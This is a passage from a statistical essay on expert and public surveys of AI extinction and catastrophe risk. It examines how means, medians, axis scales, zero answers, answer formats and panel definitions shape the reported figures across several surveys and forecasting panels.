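The percentiles convert directly because the formula keeps the answers in the same order. Converting the mean annual risk of 0.120 percent back gives 8.9 percent, but this is an upper limit on the mean of the original answers. Averaging the annual figures gives the highest answers extra weight, since an answer of 92 percent is 92 times an answer of 1 percent, whereas its annual figure is about 247 times as large. The lower limit of about 4 percent is the smallest mean that fits the other numbers in the table.

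Even at the lower limit, the mean is four times the median, compared with about three times in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The highest 5% of answers, from about eight people, add at least 1.9 percentage points to the mean. If everyone else had answered zero, the mean would still be nearly twice the actual median.

The pooled median of 1 percent describes neither group well, since it lies between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent and depends on how many of each the institute recruited. Even the separate group medians are a rather poor guide to what any one person believes, because answers varied much more within groups than between them. The group medians for 2100 differ by a factor of about 12 at most. Among superforecasters, the highest answer was around 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between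 one in a thousand and near certainty, and two were far lower.

A reader could easily miss this spread in the Forecasting Research Institute's results, because they show a 95 percent confidence interval around each median. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the interval is only twice the lower end for superforecasters, and five times the lower end for general experts on existential risk. One commenter on the institute's announcement found the intervals surprisingly narrow. Others pointed out that the intervals show how precisely the survey located the middle respondent, and that extreme answers don't affect them. The intervals are also narrower because many respondents gave the same round numbers.

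### The same answers on a linear and a logarithmic axis

On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal differences, the lower half of the tournament's answers on AI takes up very little space. These answers are all 1 percent or less, so if the axis runs from 0 to 100 percent and is 10 centimetres long, they fit into the first millimetre. They appear as a clump at zero, with the other answers scattered to the right, and someone who said one in a hundred seems to agree with someone who said one in a billion.

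On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios. An axis of the same length from one in 100 billion to 100 percent has eleven tenfold steps of about 9 millimetres each. The lower half of the answers now spreads over more than 8 centimetres, while all answers from 1 to 100 percent fall in the last 1.8 centimetres, with 10 percent and 90 percent only about 9 millimetres apart.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, redrew the institute's chart for a newsletter, using a pseudo-logarithmic axis that can include zero but still gives plenty of room to answers between 1 and 10 percent. In nearly every group the answers ran from 0 to about 75 percent. Shendruk concludes that such numbers are hunches, and that combining them turns many baseless numbers into a single baseless number. The chart does show that the participants had no shared method that led them to similar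 figures, but the spread alone doesn't show whether their reasons were baseless.

The choice of axis also affects how large a disagreement looks. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters was widest for 2100 when measured in percentage points and for 2030 when measured as a ratio. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that after attempts at persuasion, the gap on one question fell from about 5.5 to 2.5 percentage points, but that the ratio stayed at about ten to one.

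The linear axis is more useful for estimating expected deaths, because the difference between one in a million and one in a billion is negligible next to the difference between 10 and 50 percent. The logarithmic axis is better for finding out how differently people see the problem, because someone who answers one in a billion presumably has quite different reasons from someone who answers one in a hundred. The mean, like the linear axis, barely reflects differences among tiny answers. The geometric mean does reflect them, because it is calculated by averaging logarithms, and for the annual AI risks it is only about 1/22 of the ordinary mean.

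### Answers of exactly zero

A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, and a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers. Analysts who want to work with ratios must therefore delete the zeros or replace them with a tiny number they choose themselves, such as one in a quadrillion.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* deletes answers of 0 as nonsensical, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. It also supposes that the people who wrote 0 meant that the risk was astronomically low. If so, deletion has the odd effect of removing someone who thinks the risk is one in a trillion and writes 0, but keeping someone with the same opinion who types out the decimal places.

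Removing the seven zeros affects some statistics much more than others. Putting them back would lower the mean by about 4 percent of its value, or less than half a percentage point. The median would move down three or four places in the ranking and probably stay at 1 percent, since that is a popular answer. The 5th percentile would fall much further, from one in a million to the lowest or second-lowest non-zero answer, because the zeros make up 4.3 percent of the 163 answers. The lowest non-zero answer is one in 100 billion. The ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles, about 390,000 without the zeros, therefore depends partly on the decision to remove them.

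Leaving out the zeros mostly affects the superforecasters, who gave six of the seven zeros for AI, eight of the ten for nuclear war, and all five for extinction from any cause. It removes the most confident people from the less worried group, so it can make the superforecasters and experts look closer than they were.

An analyst can include the zeros when calculating the median without deciding whether they mean "impossible" or "one in a trillion", because they rank below every other answer either way.

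### Asking for "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures are between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

The researchers then asked the same people again in a different format. They showed them eight or ten events with known low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

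The examples and the answer format changed together, so comparing the medians can't separate their effects. A list of rare events may lower answers by suggesting that extinction is one of them. The format may also matter, because people mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events and "1 in a million" used for lotteries. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about which was more important and proposed experiments that would vary one at a time, for example by giving "1 in X" examples of common events such as a die landing on 5.

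Asking the question again may also have affected the answers. People who have just said 5 percent and then get the same question with a list of rare events could reasonably conclude that the researchers thought their first answer was too high.

Later work by the institute supports the suspicion that people pick from the numbers they are shown. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the new lowest number. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may just be using whatever terms the survey gives them to say that the risk is very low. Either way, it would be a mistake to conclude that the public's true belief is 1 in 30 million and that asking for percentages had hidden it.

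Examples can also raise an answer. In the interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to about 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is around 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, but researchers can check whether examples make people more accurate only when the risk has a known answer, as this one does.

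As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the format on experts or superforecasters. One employee, speaking personally, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the effect on the public would still be large. The tournament data partly support the employee's view, since participants gave answers like one in a million without the format. But they had a different kind of example, since the briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent.

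### Grace's reply, and what follows for each statistic

The experiment raises a problem for AI Impacts' results, because its respondents also answer in percentages. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that people with tiny probabilities in mind can't explain the median of 5 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Grace also finds it implausible that people who wrote 10 or 50 percent meant something minuscule, or that many respondents truly believe the risk is above 10 percent while few believe it is around 5.

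Grace adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that even if it is real, nobody has shown that the new format produces more reliable answers. She would also expect people to lower their estimates as they think more about the subject and come across other rare events, but respondents who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

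The argument about rounding is convincing for answers that are rounded estimates. But the Prolific respondents' median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5 percent, and it still collapsed. Some people may use 5 percent to mean "unlikely" rather than as a rounded estimate. The comparison with people who have thought a lot about the risk is weaker, because those who consider it negligible have little reason to keep thinking about it. Testing Grace's expectation would require following the same people over time.

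If only the respondents who answered 0 or 1 percent had much smaller probabilities in mind, as Grace thinks may well be the case, neither statistic changes much. The median stays the same because those answers were already below it. The mean falls by less than half a percentage point, even if 45 percent of respondents wrote 1 and meant zero.

Suppose instead that the effect reaches everyone who gives a single-digit percentage. In the basic 2023 question, 53 percent of respondents answered below 10 percent. If all of them meant one in a million or less, the median would drop from 5 percent to practically zero. The mean would fall by less than 3 percentage points from 16.2 percent, because their answers contribute little to it. A few extreme answers barely move the median, but it can change a lot if ordinary respondents in the middle use small numbers loosely.

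The same could be true of the Prolific experiment, where the published results are medians. For example, 51 of 100 people might answer 5 percent in the first round, and the other 49 might answer 20 percent. If the 51 switch to 1 in 15 million in the second round and the 49 keep their answer, the median falls by a factor of 750,000, but the mean falls only from 12.4 to 9.8 percent. A large drop in the median therefore doesn't show that the more worried people in the sample became less worried.

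The mean would be unreliable if the format also changed the high answers. Someone who answered 50 percent for lack of a better idea might give a far lower number after seeing a list of rare events. In a survey of a hundred people, each respondent who moves from 50 percent to nearly zero lowers the mean by about half a percentage point and shifts the median by at most one place in the ranking. To find out whether this happens, a researcher would need each person's answers in both formats, or at least the mean for each format.

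Averaging "1 in X" answers correctly requires converting them to probabilities first. The mean of 1 in 2 and 1 in 1,000,000 is about 25 percent, but averaging the two values of X gives 1 in 500,001.

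## Surveys of worried groups, where the gap narrows

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the mean was three or more times the median. The ratio is mostly smaller among people who work on AI risk or attend a lecture about it, and in one audience the mean was lower than the median.

### Safety researchers in 2020 and 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the funder Open Philanthropy or a Berkeley research centre. Forty-four people, or 38 percent, replied.

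In both questions, respondents estimated the chance that the future will turn out to be worth "drastically less" than it might have been. The cause was too little technical research on AI safety in the first question, and AI systems not doing what their deployers intended in the second. Extinction would count, and so would a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. Bensinger did not define "drastically." In the comments, he counted a loss of 10 percent of the future's value as drastic, while others thought the word meant a loss closer to 90 percent.

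The first question had a mean of 30 percent and a median of 20. The second had a mean of 40 percent and a median of 30.

Bensinger had invited readers to predict the results. One expected a mean of 14 percent and a median of 6 on the first question, because he or she thought MIRI staff would give very high answers and nearly everyone else would be in single digits. That would have looked much like the AI Impacts results. The reader was right about MIRI: the five respondents who named it as their employer averaged 70 percent on the first question and 80 percent on the second. But the 22 who named another employer averaged 19 and 28 percent. Without the five from MIRI, the overall means would still have been about 25 and 35 percent.

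Bensinger's own prediction, by contrast, was too high. He had written that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk in the first question above 10 percent. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description most closely, 11 (58 percent) did, and the other eight put it at 10 percent or below.

An earlier survey of a similar population had lower results. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) describes a questionnaire sent in August 2020 to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 (56 percent) replied. The published summary covers which kinds of AI catastrophe the respondents found most likely but omits their estimates of the overall risk. In a comment on Bensinger's results, one of the team gave a mean of 23 percent and a median of 10 percent for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time.

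These figures should have been higher than Bensinger's, because the definition was broader and included deliberate misuse of AI and catastrophes in which AI was only one factor. Part of the reason they weren't may be that just one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. Bensinger also pointed to the answer menu, which had fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, and may have made low answers seem normal. He acknowledged, too, that knowing he considered the risk high might have influenced his own respondents.

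Clarke and colleagues also asked their respondents to estimate the risk under two other conditions. The mean was 12 percent and the median 5 percent for a catastrophe within 50 years. The mean was 32 percent and the median 25 percent for a world in which people from effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety and governance. The ratio of mean to median was 2.4 for the question with the lowest median and 1.3 for the one with the highest. The same people answered all three versions, so a change in who took part can't explain the difference in ratios.

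### The Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, surveyed attendees before the event. They asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" and published the answers of the 59 people who allowed it. The question doesn't mention AI, and at least one respondent had nuclear war in mind. Another put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

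The summit attendees' mean answer was 34.1 percent and their median was 25 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50, and nine people answered 70 or higher. The standard deviation was 24.2 points, about the same as for AI researchers on the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, where the mean was lower, at 16.2 percent.

By the same calculation as for AI Impacts, the upper half of the summit attendees accounts for at least 63 percent of the mean, compared with at least 85 percent in the AI Impacts survey. The summit's published quartiles and range also give a rough maximum. Nobody answered below 5 percent and the second-lowest quarter answered 14 percent or more, so the lower half adds at least 4.75 points to the mean, and the upper half accounts for at most about 86 percent of it. If everyone had given the same answer, the upper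 half would account for 50 percent.

Several commenters objected to how attendees were selected. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the organisers' outlook. Another listed groups outside that outlook, including academic machine learning, MIRI and the campaign to pause AI. Academics would probably have given low answers, and the other two groups high ones, so a broader guest list might have widened the spread of answers without changing the median much.

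### A lecture audience at Harvard

The most worried group was an audience of volunteers. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 of about 180 attendees who completed a survey both before and after the event.

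The risk question was the basic one from AI Impacts, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but it also told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", which may have raised their answers. Respondents chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each band to calculate means.

The mean rose from 50.5 percent before the talk to 56.9 percent after it, and the median answer moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. The medians in the abstract, 50 and 70 percent, are the midpoints of those bands.

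Of the 89 listeners, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. The mean rose by 6.4 points, but a reader of the abstract would think that the typical listener had moved by 20. When answers come in bands, the median can't move by less than a whole band, and one person changing bands can move it if the audience is split closely enough.

The mean after the talk is below the whole median band because about a third of the audience still put the risk below 40 percent. An answer in the lowest band counts as 2.5 percent, which is 67.5 points below 70, while one in the highest band counts as 97.5 percent, only 27.5 points above 70.

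Midpoints are less reliable when most answers are low. A commenter describes an informal poll in an AI safety channel at the 2023 NeurIPS conference on the page *ML researchers' median probability of existential risk from AI* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The 58 answers had a mean of 32 percent, but roughly half were in the 0–20 percent band and were counted as 10 percent. The commenter suspects most of these people meant something near zero. If they all did, the mean would be about 27 percent.

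### Why the ratio falls

If the median is *d* percent, the mean must be between *d*/2 and 50 + *d*/2 percent. For a median of 5 percent, the limits are 2.5 and 52.5 percent. This range is always 50 points wide, but the median is higher in the range when *d* is larger.

| Median | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean | Highest possible ratio of mean to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 52.5% | 10.5 |
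| 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 35% | 85% | 1.2 |

With a median of 5 percent, the mean can be up to 47.5 points higher but only 2.5 points lower. With a median of 50 percent, the mean can be up to 25 points away in either direction, and with a higher median it can be further below the median than above it.

The surveys follow this pattern, though not only because of the ceiling at 100 percent:

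| Group and question | Mean | Median | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, basic question | 16.2% | 5% | 3.2 | 11 |
| Safety and governance researchers 2020, within 50 years | 12% | 5% | 2.4 | 7 |
| Same people, at any time | 23% | 10% | 2.3 | 13 |
| Bensinger's respondents 2021, first question | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 10 |
| Summit attendees 2026 | 34% | 25% | 1.4 | 9 |
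| Safety and governance researchers 2020, no further work by their movements | 32% | 25% | 1.3 | 7 |
| Bensinger's respondents 2021, second question | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |
| Harvard audience 2026, before the talk | 50.5% | 50% (midpoint) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Harvard audience 2026, after the talk | 57% | 70% (midpoint) | 0.8 | −13 |

As the median rises from 5 to 30 percent, the ratio of mean to median falls by more than half, but the difference between them stays between 7 and 13 percentage points, with no clear trend. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from dividing by a larger median. The difference disappears and then changes sign only in the Harvard audience, where the medians are around 50 percent and higher.

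Small groups can depart from the pattern. On the second question, Bensinger's respondents from OpenAI had a mean of 21 percent, lower than their median of 26, even though the median was far below 50. The five from MIRI had a median of 80 percent and a mean of 70 on the first question, but a median of 70 and a mean of 80 on the second. Their two highest answers to the second question must have averaged at least about 95 percent.

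A large ratio of mean to median is a sign of a worried minority in a mostly unworried group. It doesn't measure how worried the group is as a whole. The Harvard audience was the most worried in the table and had the lowest ratios, but a group in which everybody answered 1 percent would have a ratio of one.

Because the ratio of mean to median varies, the choice of statistic also affects comparisons between groups. The summit attendees' estimate of the risk was five times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey by the median (25 against 5 percent), but only about twice as high by the mean (34 against 16 percent). Mixing the two statistics distorts the comparison further. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, lists a mean p(doom) for 44 safety researchers in 2021 alongside medians of 5 to 10 percent for machine learning researchers. The list labels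 both correctly, but using medians throughout would lower the safety researchers' figure by ten points on either of Bensinger's questions.

### A bet on the "average"

The choice between mean and median affected how much bettors would win on one prediction market. Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* was to pay out in proportion to "the mean of all surveys" that year, weighted by sample size. Its description gave the current value as "around 5-10%", which came from the medians in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. A commenter had asked "Average or median?" by April 2025.

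The creator then ran an informal poll at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. The 21 answers had a mean of 18.7 percent and a median of 10 percent. In January 2026 the creator chose the mean, because a weighted mean of medians would be "kind of weird", and planned to use this poll unless someone pointed out another survey. A bet that the number would be high would therefore pay almost twice as much under the mean as under the median.

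The ICLR poll's mean of 18.7 percent is well above the description's 5 to 10 percent, but only 3 points above the 2022 mean for the basic AI Impacts question, which was 15.7 percent. If the 21 ICLR answers were about as spread out as those in the AI Impacts surveys, their mean has a standard error of about 5 points, so the poll is no evidence of a rise in the mean.

Another market, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), has clearer terms. It is a bet on whether the median answer in the next AI Impacts survey will be above 5 percent, and its creator specified the median from the start. One trader bet against a rise, arguing that 5 percent is a popular round number and that the median had stayed there while the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent.

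## Two expert panels of June 2026: medians in one, means in the other

One expert panel finished forecasting AI catastrophes on 10 June 2026, and the next day Slattery (2026) announced another panel's results in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. The median expert on the first panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent or less. On the second panel, the mean answer was at least 10 percent for each of 18 kinds of AI risk over about the same period. The first team reported medians and the second means, but the panels also differed in what counted as a catastrophe, who took part, and how they gave their answers.

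### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also runs the first panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP answers questions about AI in repeated waves. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also took part.

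The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the probability, under two scenarios, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

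| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| *Rapid divided by slow* | *12.5* | *5* | *5* |

The institute says in its summary that rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030. None of these figures is for extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' medians for 2100 were 12 percent for a catastrophe of this size and 3 percent for extinction.

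Panelists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The institute calculated the share of that risk each panelist attributed to AI, then took the median share, which was 67 percent in the rapid scenario and about 30 percent in the slow one. Dividing the median AI risk by the median total risk can give a different answer. For example, if three experts put the risk from AI at 1, 5 and 20 percent and the total risk at 2, 50 and 25 percent, the medians are 5 and 25 percent, which would put AI's share at 20 percent. But the shares calculated for each expert are 50, 10 and 80 percent, and their median is 50 percent.

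The institute's post gives only medians for these questions, without means, quartiles or the number of respondents, so it doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

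### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, participants answer the same questions several times, and between rounds they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes one that MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran with the University of Queensland. The 272 experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October they saw the group's results and written reasons, and could revise their ratings. They could revise them again in November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

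The study covers 24 risks, from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of answers per risk ranges from 34 to 163.

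Under business as usual, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures it was above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all of them. The paper's table gives the following means for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk, business as usual | Experts | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval | Implied standard deviation |
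|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4 | 27 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5 | 29 |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8 | 29 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6 | 20 |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1 | 20 |

AI misalignment had a mean of about 17 percent, well above the mean for false information. The five risks in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) are therefore not the five most likely catastrophes, although the article presented them that way.

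Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, which at 10 percent each would imply an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. They point out that the experts never estimated the combined probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. If AI helped someone build a biological weapon, the deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

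The bars in one chart in MIT's *Delphi findings*, on the project's website, show the average number of points that experts gave to "catastrophic". The page describes them as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", which could also mislead readers, because experts didn't have to choose a single level. The 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities could have come from every expert giving "catastrophic" 21.5 points or from about a fifth of them giving it 100.

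The paper's table doesn't include medians, but anyone can calculate them from the data Saeri and colleagues have put online. The published intervals are enough to estimate the standard deviations roughly, as shown in the last column. A 95 percent interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. The standard deviations are all larger than the means beside them and about as large as those in the AI Impacts survey, even though the Delphi experts had two chances to revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

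The mean and standard deviation for dangerous capabilities (21.5 and 27) are close to those for the 2023 AI Impacts question about loss of control (19.4 and 26), which had a median of 10 percent. The figures for false information (12.8 and 20) are close to those for the question with a 100-year deadline (14.4 and 22), which had a median of 5 percent. If the Delphi answers are distributed similarly, the medians for the five risks are around 5 to 10 percent, and the means are two to four times as high. This is only an analogy. People may favour different round numbers when they have five boxes to fill, and the median could be 15 percent.

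### A million deaths or 800 million

In LEAP, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. In the Delphi study, an outcome is catastrophic if it causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a harm that is hard to count, such as "authoritarian lock-in" or a global loss of privacy. The full scale, available from MIT FutureTech, covers ten kinds of harm. Experts who expected several kinds were instructed to use the highest level that any of them would reach, so one catastrophic harm made the whole outcome catastrophic.

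Disasters that kill a million people are fairly common, but none in the past hundred years killed a tenth of humanity. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted four million-death pandemics in that period, and its members put the chance of another natural one within about ten years at 22 percent.

Losses may also reach the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues originally set it at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down.

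In Wave 9, the LEAP panelists also forecast a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050, compared with 1 percent (slow progress) or 5 percent (rapid progress) for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year. These are all medians from the same panel, so the 12- to 62-fold difference gives an estimate of how much the definition of the outcome matters.

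The Delphi study looks only as far as 2030, so a comparison over that period is more useful. The LEAP experts see about a one in four chance that the smaller event will happen by 2031 if it happens at all. A quarter of 62 percent is about 15 percent, though multiplying medians from two questions gives only a rough figure. This is 15 times the median for the large catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress, and about 190 times the median under slow progress. The highest Delphi mean, 21.5 percent, is 22 times the first median and 270 times the second. So the definition of the event could account for most of the difference between the panels.

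The comparison probably overstates the effect of the death toll. An accident with 50 deaths would be "substantial" on the Delphi scale, two levels below catastrophic. But the smaller LEAP event doesn't include the collapse of democracy or privacy, which would count as catastrophes in the Delphi study.

Even so, the 15 percent is for an event from any AI risk, while the 21.5 percent is for dangerous capabilities alone. The Delphi experts' definition doesn't explain why the second figure is higher unless they thought political and social catastrophes were quite likely.

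Part of the answer may be that people readily blame AI. In a comment on Slattery's post, Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them because it is now part of almost everything. The Delphi experts didn't estimate the risk without AI, so their answers don't show whether AI increased it.

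### Five boxes and 100 points

The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. LEAP panelists could evidently answer in fractions of a percent, since one of their medians is 0.08%. A Delphi expert who answered in whole percentages would have to round that to 0% or 1%, but rounding up would add less than one percentage point to the mean.

A tendency to spread points evenly could add much more, and it may also have affected the AI Impacts question with five blanks. Suppose someone believes the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent but moves their answer a quarter of the way towards an even split of 20 points per box. The answer becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20, or 5.75 percent. For someone who believes the chance is 50 percent, the same habit lowers the answer to 42.5 percent.

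If everyone moves the same fraction *w* of the way toward 20 percent, a mean of *m* percent becomes (1 − *w*)*m* + 20*w*. The habit raises any mean below 20 percent and lowers any mean above it. For a rare outcome, nearly all of the movement is upwards.

In the Delphi study, no risk had a mean probability of catastrophe below 5 percent, even with pragmatic measures. This was true even of exposure to toxic content, although one expert wrote that it alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years and gave that outcome only a small probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the team turned each distribution into an average severity, by scoring the five levels from 1 to 5 and weighting them by their probabilities. An even split across the levels scores 3, or "substantial", and Saeri and colleagues report that the median scores cluster there. But a group that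 expected substantial harm would also score 3.

Not every expert spread their points across all levels of harm. One described putting 70 percent on substantial harm from discrimination and 30 percent on severe harm, which left none for catastrophe.

The format also has limits as an explanation. A pull towards 20 can't lift a mean above 20, so it can't by itself have produced the figures for dangerous capabilities and weapons. And the AI Impacts question with five blanks had a lower mean in 2023 than the one with a single blank. The format could matter most for risks close to the 10 percent line. If a risk's mean would have been 5 percent with a single blank, and everyone moved a third of the way towards an even split, the mean would rise to 10 percent and the risk would be among the 18 in the headline.

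### Who took part

Almost everyone on the Delphi panel worked on AI risk. To qualify, people needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI lab or a safety organisation, or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The LEAP panel is more mixed and includes economists and people from industry, though policy researchers are its largest group.

The Delphi team invited 826 people from its own database and through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 respondents came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more concerned than other experts. They add that experts may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in, and experts rated severity only for those risks.

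The mean answer of the 2026 summit attendees was about twice that of AI researchers. The Delphi panel was probably less worried about extreme outcomes than the summit attendees were, because it includes many people who work on discrimination, privacy or transparency. Recruitment might have doubled the panel's means, but a much larger effect would be surprising.

A second possible difference is that Delphi experts are not professional forecasters. Saeri and colleagues point to the gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. But superforecasters don't always give lower estimates than experts. In Wave 9, their median probability for the smaller AI disaster by 2050 was 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for the experts.

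The survey dates are less likely to matter. The Delphi experts answered six to nine months before the LEAP panelists, and AI systems became more capable in between. If that had any effect, it should have raised the LEAP panelists' answers.

### Means and medians

If the Delphi study's medians are about half its means or less, comparing medians would narrow the gap between the panels but not close it. For example, a median of 10 percent for dangerous capabilities would still be 10 times the LEAP median for 2030 under rapid progress and 125 times the median under slow progress.

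Switching LEAP to means could have a larger effect, because its medians for 2030 are so close to zero. On a panel of 277 experts, one person who answers 50 percent adds 0.18 percentage points to the mean, more than twice the slow-progress median of 0.08 percent. Ten such people would bring the mean to at least 1.8 percent, and the medians don't show whether the panel has ten or none.

In their methods section, Saeri and colleagues say they collected full distributions because a single estimate from each expert would have hidden that expert's uncertainty. They say they reported average distributions and means because the usual tests for consensus, which they applied to other questions, don't suit continuous distributions. That is a reason not to use consensus tests, but it doesn't explain why they chose means over medians, which they used for ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible.

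Means do have practical advantages here. Unlike medians, they are guaranteed to add up to 100 for each risk, as they did for Müller and Bostrom, and to give the same average severity whether the team averages the experts' points first or scores each expert separately and then averages the scores.

In its post on Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't explain why it used medians. It also used them for the 2022 tournament, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare.

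Together, the possible causes explain more than the whole difference. The definition alone leaves the highest Delphi mean only about 1.4 times too high, by the estimate from the smaller LEAP event. Recruitment and the choice of statistic could each account for a factor of two, and the answer format might add something for the less likely risks. At least one of these estimates must be too large, most likely the one for the definition, because a threshold of 50 deaths is much easier to reach than one of a million.

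The teams could measure the effect of choosing the mean or the median without another survey, by calculating medians for the Delphi answers and means for LEAP's. To separate the other effects, they would need new surveys that change one thing at a time. For example, half of the LEAP panel could estimate the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by filling in a single blank, while the other half divided 100 points among five death tolls, the highest being that same outcome.

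## How the press turned survey distributions into single numbers

In March 2023 the New York Times published an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They began by asking readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10 percent chance of a crash. They then cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey. They wrote that more than 700 people had taken part and that half had put the risk of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent or more.

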